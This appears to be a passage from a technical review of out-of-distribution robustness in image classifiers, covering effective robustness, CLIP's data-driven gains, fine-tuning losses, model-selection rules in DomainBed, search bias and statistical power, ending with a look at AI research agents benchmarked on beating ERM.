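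The same gain could also come from the group labels, the worst-group objective, or both. Separating the two requires a baseline that uses the same labels to balance ERM's training data, which Bai and colleagues did not include among their eight objectives. Their results establish that information about the spurious feature helps a great deal on Waterbirds, but not how much group DRO improves on using that information to balance the data.

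## The case that robustness comes from pretraining data and scale

All the methods Bai and colleagues compared on Waterbirds used frozen embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. Some researchers think most robustness comes from the size and variety of such pretraining data, and little from the training objective. DomainBed's results are consistent with this view, since using a larger backbone with ERM raised average accuracy about four times as much as switching from ERM to the best method did. But a better network is usually more accurate on all data, shifted or not, so researchers had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy before they could test this view.

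### Effective robustness

The usual measure is effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy. The prediction comes from a line fitted to baseline models, usually ordinary networks trained without any robustness technique. The points lie closer to a straight line if both accuracies are first converted to logits, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With a fitted slope w and intercept b, the predicted OOD accuracy β and the effective robustness ρ of a model f are

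$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Some researchers use the probit scale instead, which is based on the normal distribution and looks much the same.

In an invented example, the line has w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which means that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary network with 75% ID accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60% OOD accuracy. A new method reaches 80% ID and 66.7% OOD, a gain of 6.7 points under shift. Its effective robustness is zero, however, because the line predicts the same OOD accuracy for any network with 80% ID accuracy: odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A second method that stays at 75% ID and reaches 64% OOD gains only four points under shift, but all four are effective robustness.

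A user may still prefer the first method, which is more accurate on both kinds of data. A model can even gain effective robustness by getting worse. If the network with 80% ID and 66.7% OOD accuracy guessed at random among 1,000 classes half of the time, its accuracies would fall to about 40% and 33%. The line predicts only 25% OOD accuracy for a network with 40% ID accuracy, so the guessing network would have about eight points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the OOD accuracy with a technique minus the OOD accuracy without it, which is about −33 points here. A useful technique should score above zero on both measures.

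### Most techniques left models on the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They fitted a line relating ID to OOD accuracy for 78 standard models, then compared the other models with it, including 86 built for robustness and 30 trained on much more data. On ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly. The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds.

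On these photographs, the techniques designed for robustness rarely lifted a model above the line. Effective robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image chosen to fool the network).

More data was the main exception, though its benefits were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection, had −0.23. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32, or kept as few as 125 of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

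They concluded that current techniques gave little or no consistent benefit on real data. That is too sweeping for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Models with extra data again did best there, with up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, but a combination of two augmentation techniques reached 11.2. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 and also gained 5.7 points of relative robustness. A training objective or augmentation can therefore help a lot when the shift is in style, as the researchers who match methods to shifts would expect.

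### The line across thousands of models

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the line also appears outside ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of shift. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
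| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | New images of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, they varied the hyperparameters, the length of training and the number of training images, from 1% to 80% of the full set. All of these changes moved networks along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods older than deep learning followed it. Much of the tuning that made published comparisons unequal would therefore raise OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness. The relation has exceptions, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) also found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*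 that noisy data can reverse it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Two classes have average inputs μ and −μ, with equal noise in every direction. The shift multiplies the averages by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions and the choice of linear classifier doesn't depend on that direction, then

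$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84% ID accuracy gets 76% OOD, and one with 98% gets 92%. The random movement has little effect because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses.

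Pretraining data can break this pattern if they contain information about the direction of the shift, and a pretrained model may then rise above the line. But a method that uses group labels or several training domains might get the same kind of information, so although the theoretical model explains why this information matters, it doesn't show that the information should come from pretraining.

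Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on all three tasks where they tested it, but did not always raise effective robustness. After fine-tuning (further training on the task's own data), pretrained networks fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but on a different line for wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellites, which always look straight down. If that is right, the benefit of pretraining data, like that of a training objective, depends on the shift.

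### CLIP and the search for a cause

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which rose much further above the line than earlier models. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together so that an image and its caption get nearby embeddings and mismatched pairs get distant ones. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

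Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labelled training images. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy under shift. Both classifiers used the same embeddings, so the zero-shot classifier must also have contributed to the robustness.

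CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness one by one. Earlier subsampling experiments had already made the size of the training set an unlikely explanation. The remaining candidates were the source of the images, the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

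To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images and captions, as in CLIP, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same images and their class labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%, but the two kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, far below the original CLIP's. Starting the caption-trained model with the original CLIP's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

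Fang and colleagues also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness using almost no language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They started with a network pretrained on the photographs alone to give two altered copies of an image similar embeddings, then trained it as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet-trained models.

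The other two candidates did no better. In more than a hundred trials with different phrases, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses would have raised it as much. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness.

This is good evidence that the images matter much more than the captions or the loss, but it doesn't show which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of the data, but they compared whole collections, which also differ in subject matter and selection. They also could not retrain the original CLIP on altered data, because OpenAI had not released the training data.

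*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests the effect of variety more directly, by training CLIP models on datasets with controlled contents. A model trained only on natural images classified 19.5% of sketches correctly. Accuracy rose to 36.9% with a more varied dataset, including sketches of other classes, and to 44.3% when the model had also seen sketches of the tested classes. Variety therefore closed 70% of the gap between the first and third models, but the second model had already seen sketches, so they were not an entirely new domain for it. Pretraining images that resemble the tests may also explain part of the original CLIP's success, but *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reach different conclusions about this.

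### The result depends on the in-distribution test

Measuring effective robustness requires an in-distribution (ID) test set, and it is not obvious which one suits models with different training data. The ImageNet test set is in-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet but already a mild shift for a CLIP model trained on web images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ID test can reverse the result. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test was held-out YFCC images.

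Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the line becomes a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

They fitted it to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million image–caption pairs from the LAION web collection, or on mixtures of the two. The table shows average effective robustness over four shifted tests, first with ImageNet as the only in-distribution test and then with both ImageNet and LAION.

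| Training data | One ID test (pp) | Two ID tests (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Both | +3.32 | +0.16 |

The first column also shows how much the choice of baseline models matters. Shi and colleagues fitted their line to all three groups, so it passed between them, and the LAION models were about six points above it. The LAION models led the ImageNet models by 11 points, and they would have been most or all of that distance above a line fitted only to ImageNet models, like the one Fang and colleagues used.

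The difference disappears in the second column. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with one ID test to 0.982 with two. The compared models had helped to fit the plane, so applying it to other models is a stronger check. For publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. These models were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and slightly below it on two other tests, so the average hides some remaining errors.

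Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. Pretraining data still matter. A model trained on LAION does better on drawings than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so it is the better choice for classifying drawings. Under the two-test measure, the LAION model's accuracy on web images predicts this advantage. Whether to call the advantage robustness or broader ID accuracy depends on what counts as in-distribution, which is far from clear for a network trained on billions of web images. Using the measure also requires knowing the training data, which companies often keep private.

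### Whether more data still helps

Comparisons of scale seldom meet the standard of fairness that metric-learning researchers demanded for competing losses, because larger datasets usually go with larger networks, longer training and newer recipes. Comparing networks of the same architecture reduces this problem. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports results for one transformer, ViT-B/16, with five kinds of pretraining. All five versions were also trained on standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1K). AugReg is a recipe of stronger augmentation and regularisation. The last column averages the published accuracies on eight shifted versions of ImageNet.

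| Pretraining | Images | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K with AugReg | 1.2 million | 79.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 81.8 | 50.1 |
| ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 14 million | 84.5 | 57.8 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 85.3 | 60.6 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 85.5 | 61.5 |

Data clearly matter, since moving from ImageNet-1K to the larger ImageNet-21K with the AugReg recipe added 15 points under shift and only five on ImageNet. But AugReg also added almost eight points under shift on the same 14 million ImageNet-21K images. One of the eight tests uses corruptions, some of which AugReg imitates, but leaving that test out hardly changes the gain. LAION-2B has over 100 times as many images as ImageNet-21K, yet the network pretrained on it beats the AugReg ImageNet-21K network by less than four points. Those two networks also differ in training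 objective and length of training, and the two ImageNet-21K networks may differ in more than the recipe, so these differences are only rough estimates of each cause. They are still hard to reconcile with the claim that training methods contribute almost nothing.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate data from network size statistically. They tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against colour changes, overlaid patterns, corruptions and artistic renditions. Their measure was the share of correctly classified images that a network got wrong after the change. On its own, a tenfold increase in data went with a fall of 3.16 points in this failure rate. But the models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted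 both factors together, they got

$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The estimated benefit of ten times as much data shrinks to about half a point, while a network with ten times as many parameters has a failure rate 12.5 points lower. For an increase from 14 million images to 2 billion, the original estimate of the data benefit predicts that the failure rate will fall by 6.8 points, and the reduced estimate predicts that it will fall by one.

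These figures support the case for scale, but mainly for the size of the network. They are also associations among 36 models that differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images without labels, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse. Careful data selection is a plausible reason, but DINOv2 also has a different training objective. In their abstract, Zimmerli and colleagues list objectives among the decisive factors, but in their conclusion they describe the effect of the training approach as limited. They also did not measure effective robustness, because they fitted no line to predict the failure rate from in-distribution accuracy.

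### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune a large pretrained network on their own task, and this can undo some of what pretraining achieved. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how ordinary fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on the target data but significantly lowers OOD and zero-shot accuracy.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether the networks that start out most robust also finish that way. They took eight shifted versions of ImageNet, fine-tuned a network on one and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. They repeated this with each of the eight in turn. If A_pre is the accuracy of the pretrained network on test set j and A_i is its accuracy after fine-tuning on set i, the average change is

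$$RI_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

The LAION-2B network had the highest average accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on small datasets, it lost more accuracy than networks pretrained on less data and ended up below them. The same collapse occurred after pretraining on 400 million LAION images but not after pretraining on 100 million. It did not occur in the supervised networks, which were trained on class labels. Someone who compares pretrained networks only before fine-tuning can therefore pick the wrong one for a specialist task.

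The abstract also states that fine-tuning reduces robustness across pretrained models, but the network pretrained on ImageNet-1K with AugReg gained an average of 1.3 points from ordinary fine-tuning. Its results varied with the fine-tuning data, from a loss of 4.0 points with one set to a gain of 5.9 with another.

The fine-tuning method also mattered. For the same ImageNet-1K network, Hwang and colleagues raised the average gain from 1.3 points to 3.6 with WiSE-FT, which averages the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Averaging the pretrained network with three fine-tuned versions, two of them trained with a penalty for forgetting, gave a gain of 3.9 points. For the LAION-2B network, training only the last layer worked best. ERM++ and MIRO also keep a network close to its pretrained weights, so part of their advantage may come from preserving robustness the network already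 had.

Another approach is to make fine-tuning more like pretraining. *Difference Vector Equalization* keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and adds a constraint that preserves the geometric arrangement of the embeddings. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applies the same idea to adversarial fine-tuning, in which the network trains on images altered to cause errors. Keeping CLIP's original training recipe made the network significantly more robust on other datasets and under domain shifts.

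*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) gives some evidence of where the damage occurs. The researchers took two CLIP models that had been adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet and copied their layers, a few at a time, into the original network, which they tested on flowers, food and cars. As they replaced the middle and deep layers, the network became less accurate on ordinary images and less resistant to attack. They attribute this to the deep layers becoming too specialised in ImageNet's objects, and recommend changing only the shallow ones.

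## Choosing a model without target data and telling a gain from noise

Anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained network has to decide which layers to change, how long to train and what learning rate to use. Users of IRM or group DRO must also set the strength of a penalty. The best settings are the ones that work on the target domain, but in real deployment nobody has labelled target data to find them.

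This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete unless it comes with its own selection rule. One could argue that a new training objective is worth knowing about even if nobody can tune it yet, and they partly accept this. They would let researchers evaluate an incomplete method with oracle selection, provided that the researchers label the result as such, limit how often they consult the target data and never compare it with a baseline tuned without target data.

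### Three selection rules and what they assume

DomainBed implements three rules. Suppose the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the target is sketches.

- Pooled validation keeps back 20% of the images from each source and picks the network with the highest accuracy on all of them together. It assumes that sketches resemble the mixture of sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains three networks for each setting, each without one of the sources, and scores each network on the source it missed. The setting with the best average is then used to train a final network on all three sources. This assumes that the shift from one source to another is typical of the shift to sketches.
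- Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on a labelled sample of sketches. DomainBed scores only the final version of each network, so a researcher can't also pick the luckiest moment in training.

The results on Colored MNIST show how much depends on this choice. The dataset has three parts, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% (the reversed part) of the time. DomainBed holds out each part in turn. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three held-out parts, accuracy on the reversed part alone, and IRM's rank by average accuracy among the 14 algorithms.

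| Selection rule | ERM, average (%) | IRM, average (%) | ERM, reversed (%) | IRM, reversed (%) | IRM's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 51.5 | 52.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 23.1 | 2 |
| Oracle | 57.8 | 67.7 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 1 |

IRM is nominally ahead of ERM under every selection rule, but its lead grows from half a point to almost ten, and ERM drops from joint ninth place to twelfth. The 3.6-point lead under leave-one-domain-out validation means little because IRM's average has a standard error of 4.2.

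Neither source-based rule reliably selects the good IRM networks. When the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed is hidden, a network that follows colour beats one that follows shape in pooled validation, by 85% to 75%. Leave-one-domain-out validation gives the same averages, because the colour-following network scores 80% on one source domain and 90% on the other.

Leave-one-domain-out validation fails differently when the 90% part is hidden, leaving the 80% part and the reversed part as sources. A network trained only on the 80% part learns to follow colour and scores about 10% on the reversed part. A network trained only on the reversed part learns the opposite rule and scores about 20% on the 80% part. These scores average 15%, so validation selects a setting that stops the network from learning anything and leaves it guessing at 50%. ERM scored 50.0% on the hidden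 part. Pooled validation avoided this problem because colour is right on only 45% of the two sources combined, and ERM reached 71.7%.

Colored MNIST is an extreme case, but model selection also matters on photographs. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images, ERM scored 46.1% with pooled validation, 41.4% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 53.0% with oracle selection. That 11.6-point range is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the 14 algorithms under pooled validation. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, beat ERM by 1.8 points with pooled validation, 7.3 with leave-one-domain-out and 1.4 with the oracle. A researcher who tuned both methods with leave-one-domain-out validation could honestly report a gain of seven points that shrinks to less than two under either of the other rules.

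All 14 algorithms had lower average accuracy over the seven datasets with leave-one-domain-out validation than with pooled validation. ERM's average was 3.4 points lower, and Colored MNIST accounted for 2.1 of those points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that this does not make pooled validation the right rule, since oracle selection did even better.

### A rule frozen before the test

Leave-one-domain-out validation performs surprisingly poorly, given that it imitates deployment more closely than pooled validation does. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether a better version would work, taking unusual care to separate the data used to develop the selection rule from the data used to evaluate it.

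In a preliminary study on PACS and on product reviews from four categories, Zaveri found no clear improvement from choosing settings by an equal mix of the average and the lowest accuracy across held-out sources. Compared with pooled validation, this changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). When Zaveri gave the lowest accuracy less weight, the average change became positive on PACS and slightly more negative on the reviews.

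For the main study, Zaveri fixed a pool of 64 hyperparameter settings and offered the same pool to both selection rules on every task. On VLCS and OfficeHome, he measured the target accuracy of all 64 and used the results to design a new rule with two steps:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the best pooled validation accuracy.
2. Among these, choose the setting with the highest score R in leave-one-domain-out validation.

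If A_e is a setting's accuracy on held-out source e, Ā is its average over the m sources, and training uses a single seed, the score is

$$R = \bar{A} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}(A_e - \bar{A})^2}$$

R is the average accuracy minus the standard deviation across sources. In an invented example, a setting with accuracies of 60%, 62% and 64% scores 60.4, while one with 50%, 65% and 77% scores 53.0 despite its higher average. Zaveri averaged R over three training seeds to reduce noise.

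He froze the rule before training anything on two further datasets. TerraIncognita has images from four camera locations, and SVIRO has synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models. For each of the 14 targets, he used five matched seeds to train both the setting chosen by the frozen rule and the one chosen by pooled validation. He then compared their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

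| Test data | Wins for the frozen rule | Losses | Average difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 2 | 2 | +0.444 |
| SVIRO | 3 | 7 | −0.251 |
| Both, weighted equally | 5 | 9 | +0.097 |

The 95% interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to +0.960. If the rule made no difference, each target's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Zaveri therefore calculated the average for all 16,384 combinations of signs, and 84% of them gave an average at least as far from zero as the real one.

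The average difference would turn negative, to −0.05 points, if each target counted equally instead of each dataset. One car, the X5, lost 4.3 points, and without it SVIRO's average difference would be about +0.2 points.

This null result doesn't prove that the two rules are equally good. The study did not detect a difference, but the interval is compatible with a loss of more than half a point or a gain of almost a full point. To show equivalence, a researcher must state in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and the whole interval must then fall inside that margin. The interval here does fit inside ±1 point, but Zaveri set no margin, and one chosen after seeing the interval can't show equivalence. A one-point margin would also be generous in this field, because CORAL's lead over ERM in DomainBed, the largest of any method under pooled validation, was 0.9 points.

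The rule's advantage on the sources mostly failed to carry over to the target. All 14 settings it chose had a better score R than the settings chosen by pooled validation, but only five did better on the target. Zaveri offers several possible reasons without claiming to have isolated one. The shifts among the sources may differ from the shift to the target. The networks used for scoring also train on one fewer domain than the final network, so their best settings may differ from the final network's. A penalty on variation between domains can also respond to noise in a few of the measurements.

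The study also roughly estimates how much a perfect selection rule could add. On the eight VLCS and OfficeHome targets, the setting chosen by pooled validation was on average 0.94 points worse than the best of the 64. The gap was 2.06 points when choosing by the leave-one-domain-out average alone, and 1.16 when choosing by R without the shortlist. The best setting in each pool beat the median by between 2.8 and 9.5 points, so pooled validation captured most of the available gain on these photographs and drawings. The true gap may be smaller than 0.94, because taking the highest of 64 noisy measurements tends to overstate how good the best setting is.

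After the test, Zaveri compared nine variants of the rule with pooled validation on all four datasets. In one analysis, for each dataset, he picked the most promising rule using the other three and scored it on that dataset. The chosen rules scored 0.43 points below pooled validation on average, mostly because of a 1.86-point loss on VLCS. Benchmarks can therefore mislead someone choosing a selection rule as well as someone choosing a method.

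These findings come from short runs in which Zaveri trained only the last block and classifier of a ResNet-18 for 200 updates. Balanced accuracy on TerraIncognita was between 20% and 31%, and a selection rule that fails to rank such weak networks correctly might still work for well-trained ones. But the result agrees with DomainBed, which used larger networks and full fine-tuning and also found that pooled validation worked better.

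### The gain that search alone produces

Picking the best of many networks raises the reported accuracy even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that have the same true accuracy, and that chance moves each measured result up or down with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that all 20 results stay below a level m standard deviations above the mean is Φ(m)²⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one half when Φ(m) = 0.966, or m = 1.82. The best result therefore beats the mean by more than 1.82σ half of the time. Its average lead is slightly larger, because the maximum is occasionally very high:

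$$E[\max] - \mu = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx \approx 1.87\,\sigma \quad \text{for } n = 20$$

Here μ is the mean, n the number of settings and φ the normal density. With run-to-run noise of one percentage point, the best of 20 settings looks about 1.9 points better than it is if the researcher reports its score on the same data used to pick it.

| Settings tried | Average lead of the best over the mean |
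|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

A new method with 20 attempts would thus appear 1.9 points better than an identical baseline with one attempt, a gap twice CORAL's lead over ERM. Metric-learning researchers who tuned on their test classes gave themselves this kind of advantage.

Giving both methods the same number of attempts doesn't always cancel the effect, because it also grows with σ. If σ is two points for a new method and one point for the baseline, picking the best of 20 runs adds about 3.7 points to the method's score and 1.9 to the baseline's. The new method would then look better even if both had the same average.

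The remedy is to retrain the chosen setting with new seeds and score it on data that played no part in the choice. New test data alone removes only the bias that comes from which images happened to be in the test set. The rest comes from the weights of one particular network, which may really be better on the target than other networks trained with the same settings. A user who deploys that network keeps the advantage, but one who retrains with the published settings does not, and the advantage is not evidence about the method.

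DomainBed's results hint at this effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the ERM search on PACS with 100 settings instead of 20. With pooled validation, accuracy barely changed, from 85.5% to 85.2%. With oracle selection, it rose from 86.7% to 88.0%. The settings in a real search are not equally good, so some of the 1.3 points may be a real improvement that can be found only with target labels. But according to the table, even if the settings were equally good, the larger search would be expected to add 0.64σ through luck. Luck may also account for part of the two points that ERM gains from oracle selection across all datasets. If so, a better source-based rule has less than two points to recover.

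### How many runs a one-point claim needs

Noise also hides real gains. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a true difference of δ between two methods on one target. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference in one case out of 20 when none exists, with 80% power, which means detecting a true difference four times out of five. If each method's runs have a standard deviation of σ and are independent, the number of runs per method is approximately

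$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The two constants are the normal quantiles for the 5% test and 80% power. Zaveri measured how much target accuracy varied between seeds with the same settings. The median standard deviation was 2.25 points on TerraIncognita and 1.17 on SVIRO, which gives the following numbers of runs.

| True difference (pp) | Runs per method, TerraIncognita | Runs per method, SVIRO |
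|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 319 | 86 |
| 1 | 80 | 22 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 |

Few published comparisons come close to 80 runs. With three runs per method, a study could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more on one TerraIncognita camera, and with five runs, about four points or more. Even 80 runs are too few if the claim covers the whole procedure, including the search for settings. DomainBed's three repetitions include that search, and ERM's standard errors on the four cameras ranged from 1.4 to 4.4 points. These correspond to standard deviations of roughly 2.4 to 7.6 points, though three repetitions give only a crude estimate.

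Other datasets are much less noisy. On OfficeHome, CORAL led ERM by 2.2 points and both had standard errors of 0.3, so three repetitions were enough to tell the gain from noise. Researchers should therefore measure the noise on each benchmark before choosing the number of seeds, rather than use the same number for all of them.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. In a paired design, both methods use the same data split, initial weights and order of training images, and the researcher analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired results have correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), and the requirement on TerraIncognita becomes 80(1 − r) pairs. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the requirement to 40 pairs, but a correlation of zero would leave it at 80. Matching seeds may not help much when two networks train with different settings and soon diverge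 from each other. Zaveri matched the seeds of his final runs, but the sign of the difference still changed between seeds on 11 of the 14 targets.

If the noise on the four TerraIncognita cameras is independent, averaging over all four halves the standard deviation, so 20 runs on each camera are enough. The total is still 80 runs per method, but they now measure performance on the dataset as a whole, which is more useful.

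The answer applies only to those four cameras, however. To claim a gain on new cameras, a researcher must also account for the method helping in some places and hurting in others, and extra seeds can't reduce that variation. The ten differences on SVIRO have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Noise from five seeds would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between cars. Even with unlimited seeds, a researcher would need nearly 20 cars to detect an average gain of one point. Most domain generalisation benchmarks have between three and ten domains, which is enough to establish large average gains on new domains but seldom small ones.

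On TerraIncognita, the four differences had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with the 1.4 that seed noise alone would produce. The frozen rule's best result there was a gain of 2.7 points at one camera, and the difference was positive for all five seeds. It was also the largest of 14 differences, so it probably overstates the benefit.

### AI agents that try to beat ERM

Automated research makes repeated search a bigger problem, because software can try far more ideas than a person can. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six AI research agents 18 machine-learning tasks, two of which were to improve on DomainBed's ERM. Each agent is a program in which a language model, GPT-5.4, proposes a change to the training code and uses the result to choose what to try next. Each agent had 100 attempts per task and ran the whole task three times. The table shows gains in accuracy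 over ERM, with the spread across the three runs. Zou and colleagues counted any result below ERM as a gain of zero.

| Agent | Colored MNIST, average (pp) | Colored MNIST, best round (pp) | OfficeHome, average (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 24.5 ± 18.2 | 39.2 | 1.4 |
| OpenEvolve | 24.2 ± 20.0 | 45.4 | 1.3 |
| AIDE | 23.1 ± 19.8 | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| AIRA | 16.5 ± 21.1 | 40.8 | 1.2 |
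| The AI Scientist v1 | 7.1 ± 4.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Autoresearch | 6.7 ± 5.3 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

On Colored MNIST, OpenEvolve's best round reached 74.1%, close to the 75% limit for a network that ignores colour, while ERM scored 28.7%. But OpenEvolve's other two rounds averaged a gain of less than 14 points, and three rounds are too few to rank the top four agents when results vary this much. On OfficeHome, no agent's average gain exceeded 1.4 points, in line with what human researchers have achieved there.

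The value of the Colored MNIST result depends on whether the agents received feedback from the target domain. Zou and colleagues kept the test set hidden. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark software ran a single test at the end, on the version of the code with the best validation score. However, the paper does not specify which domain the validation images for this task came from. If they came from the reversed part of the dataset, the agents had up to 100 rounds of feedback from the target domain, which is oracle selection with up to five times as many evaluations on target data as DomainBed allows.

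Two clues suggest this. ERM's starting score of 28.7% is exactly what DomainBed reports for ERM on the reversed part with oracle selection, whereas pooled validation gives 10.0%. A search guided by source accuracy should also favour networks that rely on colour, for the reasons above, and such networks would not reach 74%. Neither clue is conclusive, and the match could be a coincidence. Until someone checks the validation split, these gains are weak evidence that an agent can find a robust method without target labels.

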